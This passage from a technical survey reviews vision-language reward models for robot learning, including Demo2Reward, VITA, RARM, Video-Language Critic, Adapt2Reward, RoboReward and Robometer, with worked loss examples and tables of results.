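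The instruction sets a multiplier γ and an offset β for each visual feature x, and the head uses γx + β in place of x. For example, if x were 0.8 for a nearly open drawer, "open the drawer" could set γ = 1 and β = 0, which leaves 0.8, while "close the drawer" could set γ = −1 and β = 1, which gives 0.2.

Like FuRL, the method trains on pairs. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the better and the worse image, the loss is

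log(1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)/2)).

The loss is 0.31 when the better image's score is higher by 2, and 1.31 when it is lower by 2. The simulator's hand-written reward determined which image in each pair was better, so the training labels were much more detailed than FuRL's. Krack and colleagues used 770 trajectories from 24 tasks, combining expert and random behaviour so that the head would also learn about states experts rarely visit.

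On new trajectories from the training tasks, the head ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.06 to 0.7. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best camera position and wording for each task. Accuracy fell for larger differences. The researchers attribute this to cases where an object slips from the gripper, which can sharply lower the true reward while hardly changing the picture. Better training of the head would not solve this problem because the features lack the necessary detail.

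They also tested the head on closing a drawer, after training it on tasks that included opening a drawer but not closing one. Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to chance. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because the true reward was almost always zero during random behaviour. On expert trajectories, Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) fell from 0.94 to 0.72, which means the share in the right order fell from 97% to 86%. Some of what the head had learned about drawers carried over, but it was not a reliable reward for a new task.

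The evidence is even weaker for a change of appearance. Krack and colleagues trained the head on a simulated cube-lifting task, then applied it to expert attempts by a real robot. The plotted scores looked reasonable, but there was no true reward to compare them with.

Their way of using the score could help other methods too. They keep the simulator's success signal as the main reward and add

F = γφ(next image) − φ(current image),

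where φ is the head's score and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, moving from a score of 0.2 to an overrated pose at 0.9 earns 0.7, and moving back costs 0.7. Staying there earns nothing, whereas FuRL's formula would pay the robot at every step. In theory, adding F cannot change which policy is best, however wrong the score is. The guarantee requires φ to depend only on the true state, and Krack and colleagues acknowledge that an image can hide part of it. In tests on eight training tasks, most required either the simulator's dense reward or this predicted one. Neither was enough for the assembly task.

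### Rewording the instruction

A developer can try to correct a generative VLM's judgment by changing the prompt. Even with LIV, Fu and colleagues found that "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" led to faster learning than "Open a drawer." *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) introduces Demo2Reward, a method that automates the search for better wording. It uses a frozen Qwen3-VL-8B model to judge whether five frames from a video show success.

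It works as follows:

1. A person labels when the task is complete in a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on the real robot.
2. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start but end at different times. Clips that end too early serve as failures.
3. A second VLM sees the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
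4. The new instruction replaces the old one if it improves the judgments. The search runs for 100 steps and starts again several times.

The measure of improvement is

(share of failures judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of successes judged correctly).

Recognised successes get a small weight because rewarding a failure is more dangerous than missing a success. For placing a can in a container, the judge accepted 26.1% of failures as successes with the original instruction and none with the new one. The share of successes it recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%, but the measure still rose from 0.749 to 1.007.

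A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.000, so the measure can favour a judge that rarely gives a reward. For fitting a square nut onto a peg, false successes fell from 1.4% to zero, but recognised successes also fell, from 33.3% to 6.7%. The measure rose to 1.0007, barely above the 1.000 of always answering "no". The percentages also come from very few clips, since 6.7% would be one clip in 15.

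Even so, policies trained with the new instructions did better on both tasks than those trained with the original ones. In Meta-World, the success rate rose by up to 40%. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-defined success test. After roughly 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

The zero false-success rates were measured on the same clips that guided the search. Those clips also contain no real failures, such as dropping the can or putting it in the wrong container, only unfinished successes. A developer would still need to check the judge on the robot's own failed attempts, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

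Some of the discovered instructions depend closely on how the scene looks. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine required a small green dot to be visible near the spout, a marker a real kitchen would lack. Another instruction described a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording can match the model's perception better than an accurate description. They warn that the instructions may overfit if visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

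Rewording the prompt cannot recover a detail that is missing from the model's image features. It can direct the model to a visible substitute, such as whether the gripper has let go of the can. This works as long as the substitute and the real outcome occur together, but a robot in training may learn to produce only the substitute.

### Updating a small network during the video

Rewarding DINO and Demo2Reward settle their corrections before the robot starts training, while FuRL and the method of Koussios and colleagues keep updating theirs as the robot learns. Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, instead update a small network while it watches each video, without using any labels from that video. A frozen CLIP model supplies an image embedding and a text embedding for each frame, and z is the two joined together. The small network f then takes one training step on

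‖f(Az) − Bz‖²,

where A and B are learned matrices that produce two different views of z. After the update, another network uses the output of f to estimate how much of the task is complete.

The update has no obvious connection with progress, so earlier training has to create one. Ziakas and Russo used 2,986 expert demonstrations from a toy kitchen, labelled by elapsed time, to adjust the matrices and the network's starting weights until the updates improved the progress estimates. VITA therefore needs robot data for this earlier training, but none from the new environment.

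They compared VOC on videos with new backgrounds, tasks and robots. In the table, "fixed head" is a network trained on the same demonstrations that scores each frame separately, and "GRU" is a network that has a memory but is not updated during the test. GVL is the shuffled-frame method of Ma and colleagues, run here with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Test videos | CLIP similarity | Fixed head | GVL | GRU | VITA |
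|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kitchen and robot | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| In front of a laundry machine | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Folding cloth on a desk | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Sweeping in a tray | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Same kitchen, different robot | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Stacking elsewhere, different robot | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

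VITA did much better than the fixed head, but the GRU came close to VITA and sometimes beat it, so most of the gain seems to come from retaining information from earlier frames. When Ziakas and Russo reset the small network before every frame, VITA's VOC in the original kitchen fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

Memory is a problem for this test because a model can also score well on VOC by tracking elapsed time. A one-parameter version of VITA shows how this could happen. Suppose f multiplies its input by θ, the input is 1, the target is 0.8 and θ starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes θ to 0.56, and a second step on an identical frame changes it to 0.608. The network changes even when the frame doesn't, so its progress estimate could keep rising while the robot stands still.

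Ziakas and Russo tried to prevent this by training on the most varied sections of each video. VITA's VOC was higher on expert videos than on any of five sets of videos from a heavily randomised controller, while the GRU's was higher in four of the five comparisons. This is encouraging, but it shows only a difference between averages, and the comparisons included no near misses.

The VITA paper also used the scores to train policies from recorded expert demonstrations in Meta-World. Policies trained with VITA's scores achieved an average return of 0.815, compared with 0.779 for the simulator's dense reward, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Every other method reached at least 0.746, including plain CLIP similarity, which had hardly followed progress on the real videos. A policy may do well even with a poor reward when it has expert recordings to learn from. The experiment does not test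 whether a robot exploring by itself would exploit VITA's errors.

If CLIP gives a half-open and a fully closed drawer the same embedding, VITA can still score them differently because its small network has changed between the two frames. The network might use the arm's earlier movement to predict that the drawer is probably closed. But the embedding doesn't show whether it is, so if the gripper made the same movement and just missed the handle, VITA could give the same score.

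### Withholding the reward when a match is poor

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep unreliable judgments out of the reward. Their model compares five-frame clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration, so it needs no text instruction. They added LoRA adapters and a small comparison network to DINOv3, trained these additions once on general videos of people, animals and vehicles, and then kept all the weights fixed for every robot task. During training, they treated clips played backwards as mismatches, which encouraged the model to represent the direction of motion.

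For each new clip, RARM finds the best match in the demonstration. It accepts the match only if the score reaches

threshold = m − 0.5,

where m is the highest score that the matched reference clip receives when compared with clips from its own demonstration. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the accepted match is further along than any earlier one, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose the robot has reached 40% progress and its latest clip best matches the demonstration at 60%. If m is 2.0, the threshold is 1.5. A match of 1.7 raises progress to 60% and earns a reward, while a match of 1.3 leaves progress at 40% and earns nothing. Moving back and forth between the two positions earns no further reward.

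Yang and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt. RARM gave the failure half as much reward as the success, but 1.89 times as much when its confidence threshold was removed. The other reward models, using the same counting rule without a threshold, gave the failure 82% to 97% as much reward as the success. This is only one pair of attempts, but RARM also did better when used to train policies on a real two-armed robot. The table shows successes in 30 tests after 90 training attempts.

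| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The paper does not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The gap for shirt folding is large, but RARM had an advantage there because it could reward partial folds, which the success signal ignores. RARM also had a demonstration from the same robot, whereas Robometer used the instruction.

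To test the effect of appearance, Yang and colleagues edited the frames of one successful shirt-folding attempt and compared them with a different, unedited demonstration. They added white glare spots, a green tint, a black box over part of the picture, or a perspective warp imitating a tilted and turned camera. In all four cases, the estimated progress still rose nearly in a straight line.

The test is useful but limited. The edits left the underlying recording unchanged, and a flat image warp cannot show parts of the scene that would come into view if the camera moved. Yang and colleagues report no error figures for the four curves. They also did not edit a failed attempt, so it is unknown whether glare or a tint could make a failure pass the threshold.

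A separate experiment varied the demonstration for a pulling task in Meta-World. RARM worked about as well with a video of a differently coloured and shaped object, or with a video generated from a single picture and an instruction, as with an ordinary demonstration. A developer might therefore not need to record a demonstration for every task, although this result covers only one task.

The threshold changes the kind of error an unfamiliar appearance causes. If new lighting lowered every match score by 0.6, clips that had matched as well as the demonstration itself would fall below the threshold, and the robot would earn nothing. That would slow learning, but Huang and colleagues found that missing rewards do less harm than rewards for failure. The threshold does not prevent rewards for failure when the features miss the detail that separates success from failure. A secure grip and a slipping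 one may look the same in a five-frame clip, in which case both match the demonstration well and earn the reward.

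## Fine-tuning on robot video

A small network on top of a frozen model can only use details that the model already captures. Fine-tuning the image network can change which details it captures, but this requires training videos. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on robot video from two sources, the simulator in which the robot would later learn and a collection of recordings from real laboratories. If the laboratory recordings worked as well as the simulator video, a developer would not need to record anything in the robot's own environment.

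### How Video-Language Critic scores a video

Video-Language Critic (VLC) starts from CLIP's image and text networks. The image network processes 12 frames spread over the video, one at a time. The frame features, in order, and the embedding of the instruction then go into a transformer, a network that can relate any item in a sequence to any other. The transformer outputs a score for each point in the video.

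CLIP itself would compress the video and the instruction into separate embeddings and compare them. Alakuijala and colleagues found that this lost too much information about whether the robot had completed the task. In another simulator, they measured how often the model scored the one successful video highest among several attempts from the same starting scene. Processing the frames and the instruction together raised this rate from 60% to 80%.

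They fine-tune both CLIP networks and train the transformer from scratch, using two losses. The first is contrastive. If S(v, c) is the score of video v with instruction c, the loss for a matching pair is

−log [e^S(v, c) / Σ e^S(v′, c)],

where the sum covers all the videos v′ in the batch. A second version of this loss matches each video with the right instruction. Failed attempts have no instruction of their own and only enter the sum as wrong answers. Suppose the correct video scores 3 and an unrelated one scores 1, which gives a loss of 0.13. Adding a failed attempt that scores 2.5 raises the loss to 0.55. Without such failures, the model could do well by checking whether the objects in the instruction appear in the video.

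The second loss penalises any drop in the score during a successful video:

33 × Σ max(0, S(first t frames, c) − S(first t + 1 frames, c)).

For scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, only the drop from 3 to 2 adds to the penalty, which is 33. The penalty would be zero for a constant score or one that just counted frames, so the contrastive loss has to rule these out by requiring failures and unrelated videos to score lower. Adding the ranking loss raised accuracy in the same test from 80% to 88%, although each figure has an uncertainty of about five percentage points.

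### Meta-World video and real-robot video

The Meta-World training set had 40 successful demonstrations for each of 50 tasks, or 2,000. Alakuijala and colleagues added 1,600 failures by replacing each of the demonstrator's actions with a random one 70% of the time. The outside data consisted of 698,000 episodes with instructions, taken from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robots and laboratories. Only 0.33% of these episodes show a Sawyer arm, the robot that Meta-World simulates.

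Separate policies then learned 25 Meta-World tasks, with five training runs per task. The reward was the VLC score, shifted to start each episode at zero and rescaled, plus 50 times the sparse task reward. As in RoboCLIP's experiments, the policies received exact object positions, so only the reward depended on images.

The table shows success rates, with standard errors, after as much training as it took to solve the task with the simulator's hand-written reward. The percentages therefore measure how fast the robot learned.

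| Tasks | Sparse task reward only | VLC trained on Open X | VLC trained on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier tasks | 53 ± 6% | 54 ± 6% | 65 ± 5% |
| 13 harder tasks | 62 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% | 91 ± 3% |
| All 25 | 58 ± 4% | 63 ± 4% | 78 ± 3% |

(The harder tasks allow more training steps, which is probably why the sparse reward did better on them.)

If the errors are independent, the 20-point gain from Meta-World video is about four times its standard error. The five-point gain from Open X is smaller than its standard error and could be due to chance. Alakuijala and colleagues also report that the Open X model made learning 2.1 times as fast on average, counting only tasks that the robot learned both with and without it. The robot learned three of these tasks six or seven times as fast. If 2.1 is a simple average, it learned the rest at most about 1.5 times as fast on average.

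Fine-tuning on Open X thus helped less, despite using nearly 200 times as many videos. Appearance is only one of several differences that could explain the 15-point gap between the two models. The Open X videos also show different robots, tasks and styles of instruction. The Meta-World set contained examples of every task the robot had to learn, along with failed attempts, and the paper describes no failed attempts for Open X. To isolate the effect of appearance, an experimenter could re-render the Meta-World videos with different textures and lighting, train a second model on them, and test both models in the original simulator.

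The two sources may also be useful for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model, ReWiND, on both Meta-World and Open X videos, then left out each source in turn. Without Meta-World videos, the scores tracked successful demonstrations poorly and did not distinguish between failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Without Open X, the model did worse on new tasks and was less robust to changes in its input. They attribute this to the greater variety of instructions in Open X.

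### New tasks and darker images

Another experiment kept the simulator and robot the same but changed the tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues trained VLC on videos of roughly 1,600 successes and 1,300 failures from 40 Meta-World tasks, then tested it on six other tasks. They also fine-tuned five earlier reward models on the same videos.

| Reward added to the sparse task reward | Success on six new tasks |
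|---|---|
| VLC | 72 ± 11% |
| LOReL | 59 ± 9% |
| RoboCLIP | 50 ± 12% |
| None | 41 ± 8% |
| LIV | 39 ± 11% |
| Voltron | 29 ± 9% |
| R3M | 16 ± 10% |

VLC scored 31 points higher than the sparse reward alone (the paper's text gives 34). Its 13-point lead over LOReL is less certain because there were only six tasks. The 39% average for LIV may also be wrong, since the paper lists 30% for the two easier tasks and 63% for the four harder ones, which would average 52%. If 63% is a misprint for 43%, the 39% is correct.

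Rewards from R3M and Voltron slowed learning even after the models were fine-tuned on video from the right simulator. RoboCLIP was also fine-tuned on video from the simulator, but its lead over the sparse reward is within the margin of error. It still gave only one score at the end of each episode, a limitation unrelated to visual appearance.

In an appendix, Alakuijala and colleagues reduced the brightness setting from 0.3 to 0.01 and added random noise to every pixel. These changes somewhat affected learning on two of six tasks and did not affect it on the other four. This is encouraging, but the robot still received the sparse task reward, so it could have learned some tasks even if the VLC score had become less accurate. The test did not include new textures, backgrounds or camera positions.

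*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) argues that VLC, LIV and ReWiND tend to overfit to the look of their training videos and fail to score scenes correctly when the task state is the same but the appearance differs. The paper's own method tracks points on the gripper and objects and calculates the reward from their relative motion, so appearance can affect the reward only by causing tracking errors.

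### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

A model fine-tuned on a small set of robot videos may overfit, learning details of those videos that do not hold elsewhere. It may also lose abilities from its original training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training only a final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained image network with training the whole network. Across ten tests, training the whole network gave higher average accuracy on images like the training images (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on images of a different kind (59% versus 66%).

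For example, let x₁ be how far a drawer has closed in the developer's simulator, and x₂ the same quantity in a workshop missing from the training data. Suppose the pretrained network computes the feature x₁ + x₂, a new final layer multiplies it by v, and the correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Training only v on simulator images gives v = 2, which is also correct for the workshop.

Now suppose that v starts at 0 and training adjusts the whole network in small steps. Both v and the weight on x₁ grow until their product is 2, while the weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training image involves x₂. Training ends with v at about 1.25 and the feature at about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The simulator score is still correct, but the workshop score is only about 1.25x₂, so the gap between success and failure there is more than a third smaller than it should be. In a network with many features, such changes can also put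 scores in the wrong order.

Kumar and colleagues recommend training the final layer first and then the whole network, because the features change less when the final layer already works. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by 1% on familiar images and 10% on unfamiliar ones. VLC trains a new transformer while it fine-tunes CLIP, so it may have the same problem as ordinary fine-tuning. Its experiments do not include the two-step method.

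Fine-tuning the whole network can still be the better choice. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, it could perform better even on the different images when the pretrained features were poor or the two kinds of image were very similar. A developer whose frozen model already fails in the simulator therefore risks less by fine-tuning it. The damage matters more if the lighting or camera will change later, or if the same model must also work in other environments.

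*LIV* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on Meta-World data improved its rewards but made its image features much worse for training policies.

Much of the newer evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are VLMs fine-tuned to output robot movements. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, OpenVLA, with the VLM it was built from. The original model's representations of cups, bottles and knives formed separate groups, but OpenVLA's overlapped. OpenVLA was also much worse at identifying traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. It was not much worse at identifying colours, which matter in ordinary robot tasks. Keeping OpenVLA's image features close to those of a frozen model during further fine-tuning improved success in altered scenes by up to a relative 10%.

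Developers often try to prevent forgetting by mixing general images and text into the robot data. The results conflict:

- *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot-only training lowered a VLM's score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general data did not prevent the decline.
- *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) found that joint training preserved most of the original model's abilities, while a version without general data scored zero on all the tests.
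- *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding a good ratio of robot to general data takes many training runs.

Guessing on POPE should get about half the answers right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise the objects.

Forgetting can also go unnoticed if developers test only in familiar scenes. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the robot policy Pi0 on a series of simulated tasks while replaying examples of earlier ones. Average success on earlier tasks changed by less than four percentage points in the original scenes. It fell by 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks, in scenes with changes such as new textures, lighting or camera positions.

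The image network changed little in this experiment. Most of the change was in the layers that combine images with text and the layers that produce actions. Ruiz and colleagues then trained linear models to read the positions of the gripper and objects from Pi0's internal features. Linear models trained on the original scenes did badly in the altered ones, but new ones trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the information. If reward models behave similarly, retraining a small final network on images from a new workshop might restore the score's accuracy. Reward models may also suffer less damage, because scoring a video against a sentence is closer to a VLM's original training than producing movements is.

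### Human video and failure prompts in Adapt2Reward

In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a method for developers who have robot videos of only a few tasks in one environment. They start from Singularity, a video-language model already fine-tuned on about 221,000 clips of people handling objects. They then train it further on batches of eight successful robot videos, eight failed ones and eight human clips drawn from a subset of the originals. The human clips should help the model retain what it learned from varied scenes. A contrastive loss also brings together the embeddings of human and robot videos that show the same action.

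Human video collections contain few failed attempts, so a model trained on them may distinguish opening a drawer from closing it but fail to detect when the drawer is left slightly open. A standard remedy is to train the model to output 1 for successes and 0 for failures. With little robot data, however, the model may learn to give high scores only to videos that resemble the training successes.

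Adapt2Reward instead groups the failed videos of each task into three clusters by their embeddings, and updates the clusters after each pass through the data. In the drawer-closing task, one cluster mostly contained random movement away from the drawer. In another, the robot closed the drawer and reopened it, and in the third it lined up with the drawer but did not finish closing it. Each cluster gets a failure prompt, a short sequence of learned numbers that is placed before the embedded instruction and acts as a description of that kind of failure.

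For a successful video with embedding v and instruction embedding t, training raises

e^(v·t/τ) / (Σ e^(v·t′/τ) + Σ e^(v·f/τ)),

where t′ runs over the instructions in the batch, f over the task's three failure descriptions, and τ is a scaling constant. Suppose the values in the exponents are 3 for the correct instruction, 1 for another instruction, and 2, 1 and 0 for the failure descriptions. The fraction is 0.59, compared with 0.88 if the failure descriptions were left out. Training therefore continues to push the successful video away from descriptions of failure after the model has identified the task. A similar loss matches each failed video with its own cluster's description.

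Yang and colleagues trained on 280 successful and 280 failed robot videos for each of three tasks in a version of Meta-World, then tested on four other tasks, such as closing a drawer after training on opening one. A separate network predicted the videos that would result from 300 random action sequences, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score.

| Training videos | LIV | Adapt2Reward |
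|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 38.8% | 69.3% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 39.0% | 67.0% |

Random actions succeeded in 15.3% of attempts. Concept2Robot, an older reward model trained only on human video, reached 33.8%, more than Adapt2Reward with robot video alone. This fits the explanation that narrow robot data causes overfitting and forgetting. Singularity had already learned from the same human collection, so the added clips partly repeated its earlier training data. Testing Singularity without any robot training would show more directly how much that training made it forget.

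In another experiment, the robot videos covered all four test tasks. Yang and colleagues changed the colours of the environment, then changed the viewpoint as well, and finally rearranged the objects too. Averaged over the original and altered environments, Adapt2Reward's success rate was more than 28% higher than that of the next best method. Increasing the number of robot videos from 100 to 560 helped considerably, but increasing it to 1,000 gave little further improvement. The reward model handled new appearances without further training, but the video prediction network had trained on 10,000 random episodes from each altered environment, so the complete system still needed data from every environment.

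Yang and colleagues also used the score for reinforcement learning in a second simulator. For pushing a box onto a book, success fell from 93% to 81% with a new viewpoint and to 61% with distracting objects in the scene. On the three other tasks in the viewpoint test, success fell by at most two percentage points. All these experiments took place in simulation, and the researchers expect more varied failures in real settings.

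### Different losses on the same data

New reward models often differ from earlier ones in training loss, data and underlying network all at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) kept the data and network fixed and changed only the loss. They fine-tuned SigLIP2, a newer model similar to CLIP, with LoRA adapters on 132 expert trajectories from Meta-World, filmed from three camera positions. They then tested it on pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door, none of which were in the training set.

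The simplest option was a triplet loss, which takes two frames from the same demonstration and penalises the model unless the later frame scores at least 0.3 higher than the earlier one. FuRL uses almost the same loss to compare frames within a successful attempt, but Roy and colleagues apply it to the image-text model itself.

They then asked each model which of two moments from random or imperfect attempts had the higher true reward. They also measured VOC on expert attempts.

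| Training loss | Correct order | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| LIV's loss | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| R3M's loss | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Triplet loss | 68.9% | 0.63 |

The untuned model did no better than guessing. On expert button presses, averaging its scores over the three cameras gave a VOC of −0.56, so its score tended to fall as the robot got closer to succeeding. Fine-tuning with the triplet loss raised the VOC to 0.95. A modest number of demonstrations from the right simulator can therefore correct a badly misaligned score, even for a new task. None of the losses worked well for opening a door, where the triplet model's VOC was only 0.07 with the combined cameras.

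Roy and colleagues conclude that differences in data and network design may explain much of the apparent progress in earlier work. The small gap between the triplet and R3M losses supports this, since the more complicated loss brought no advantage. But the choice of loss still mattered. With the same demonstrations, the triplet loss gained 22 points and LIV's loss only five. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LIV, whose loss was unstable and needed a lower learning rate. *LIV* reports that fine-tuning a CLIP model on Meta-World data worked better with its loss than with CLIP's, scoring 45.3 compared with 30.7 when a planner used the resulting rewards.

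The study did not vary the amount or source of the data, so it cannot show how much each contributes. It also did not train any policies, and even the best model put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Still, a simple ranking loss is a sensible first choice for a developer with a few demonstrations per task. The starting model may matter more than further changes to the loss. *Robometer* (2026) found that fine-tuning a reward model already trained on many robots gave substantially better rankings than fine-tuning the general VLM it was built on.

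## Reward models trained once on many robots

Fine-tuning a reward model for one simulator or workshop requires videos from that setting, and a developer may have to repeat the work when the scene changes. A developer can instead train one model on so many robots, rooms and camera positions that a new workshop resembles something in its training data. Other developers can then use the model without further training. RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models took this approach in 2026. All three start from Qwen3-VL, an open generative VLM, but they differ in how they learn about failure.

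### How RoboReward creates failures

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of real-robot recordings. Most come from Open X-Embodiment, and the team treated all of these as successful demonstrations. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each of its member collections, because many of the collections repeat one task in one scene. The rest come from RoboArena, in which people tested robot policies on Franka arms in many scenes and scored how far each attempt got, so these recordings include real failures.

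The model takes the video of an episode and outputs a grade from 1 to 5. A 5 means the final scene meets every requirement of the instruction, a 4 means it misses one minor requirement, and a 1 means nothing relevant has changed. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after a simulation experiment. Policies learned almost as fast from a model's progress scores as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a model that output only success or failure. A five-step scale worked about as well as a continuous one.

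They used two methods to make low-graded examples from successful videos:

- Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans the failures, a smaller language model writes an instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent sets.
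- Clipping keeps the instruction and ends the video early, before the robot has finished.

With these additions, the training set has 45,072 examples. Only the RoboArena recordings, about 16% of the total, can show a robot's own mistakes, because the relabelled and clipped videos all come from successes.

Lee and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They froze the image network and trained only the language model and the layers that combine images with text. Any improvement therefore came from better use of existing image features.

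### RoboReward on its benchmark and on a real robot

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples. The table shows the average grading error for seven of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

| Model | All examples | RoboArena | Open X |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
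| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.04 |

Training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.23 on the Open X examples but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, where people assigned the scores. The Open X test examples come from the same relabelling and clipping process as the training examples, so the model may partly have learned how that process assigns grades. GPT-5 mini's role in the process may also help explain why it did better than the larger GPT-5. People checked every test example and discarded those with wrong grades, but they could see GPT-5 mini's explanation while checking.

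The benchmark mostly tests new instructions in familiar places. Lee and colleagues separated the training and test sets by original task description, but not by scene. For example, one toy kitchen collection supplied 2,428 training examples and 100 test examples. Even so, accuracy varied widely between collections. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on a collection of two-armed towel handling, although the training set included examples from it.

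The robot experiments are a better test of new scenes. Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm in two setups that were not in the training data, though that data included 3,826 examples of WidowX arms in other setups. A learning algorithm then improved an existing policy using a reward given at the end of each episode. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
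|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Neither VLM was fine-tuned further for these setups. With 20 trials, the 25-point gap between RoboReward and the person on the toy task has a standard error of about 15 points. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is clearer, at 40 and 35 points.

Gemini recognised the scene but misjudged contact and position, so its mistakes don't look like the result of an unfamiliar appearance. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt a 5. When asked to describe the video, it correctly identified the wooden box, its black handle and a can of green beans in the background, but it also described the fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box. In another video, the robot held the toy above the towel without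 putting it down, and Gemini again gave a 5.

### Comparisons between attempts in Robometer

RoboReward needs a grade for every training video. Robometer can also learn from ungraded failures, because part of its training only requires the model to choose the better of two videos.

Its training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories, but a recording with several instructions or camera views can count more than once. For instance, 34,098 recordings of a two-armed robot account for 216,911 of the trajectories. About 140,000 trajectories, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes with failed or clumsy attempts. Nearly three-quarters of these come from simulators, so mixed-quality collections from real robots make up less than 4% of the set.

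*Robometer* adds together three losses. The progress loss trains the model to give frame t of a successful video with T frames the score t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. The success loss trains it to recognise when the task is complete. These labels don't suit a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall. The preference loss handles such attempts by comparing two videos:

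−log p(better video),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the better video. The loss is 0.22 if this probability is 0.8, and 1.20 if it is 0.3.

The pairs come from three sources:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, with an instruction that matches only one of them
- a successful clip and a version that rewinds partway through, as if the robot had closed a drawer and then reopened it

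Both videos always have eight frames, so the model cannot choose between them by length. In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same collection, which makes the look of the scene less useful for choosing. The other half combine videos from different collections to make the model more robust to changes of scene.

### Familiar and unseen scenes

Robometer's developers tested it on new recordings they made in six scenes at the University of Southern California (USC), MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas. None of the models in the comparison had trained on these recordings. The paper's main text gives the set's size as 976 trajectories, but an appendix lists 571. The "familiar" videos in the table are also new, but come from collections that Robometer trained on. VOC here uses linear instead of rank correlation.

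| Model | VOC, familiar | VOC, unseen | Kendall's tau, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

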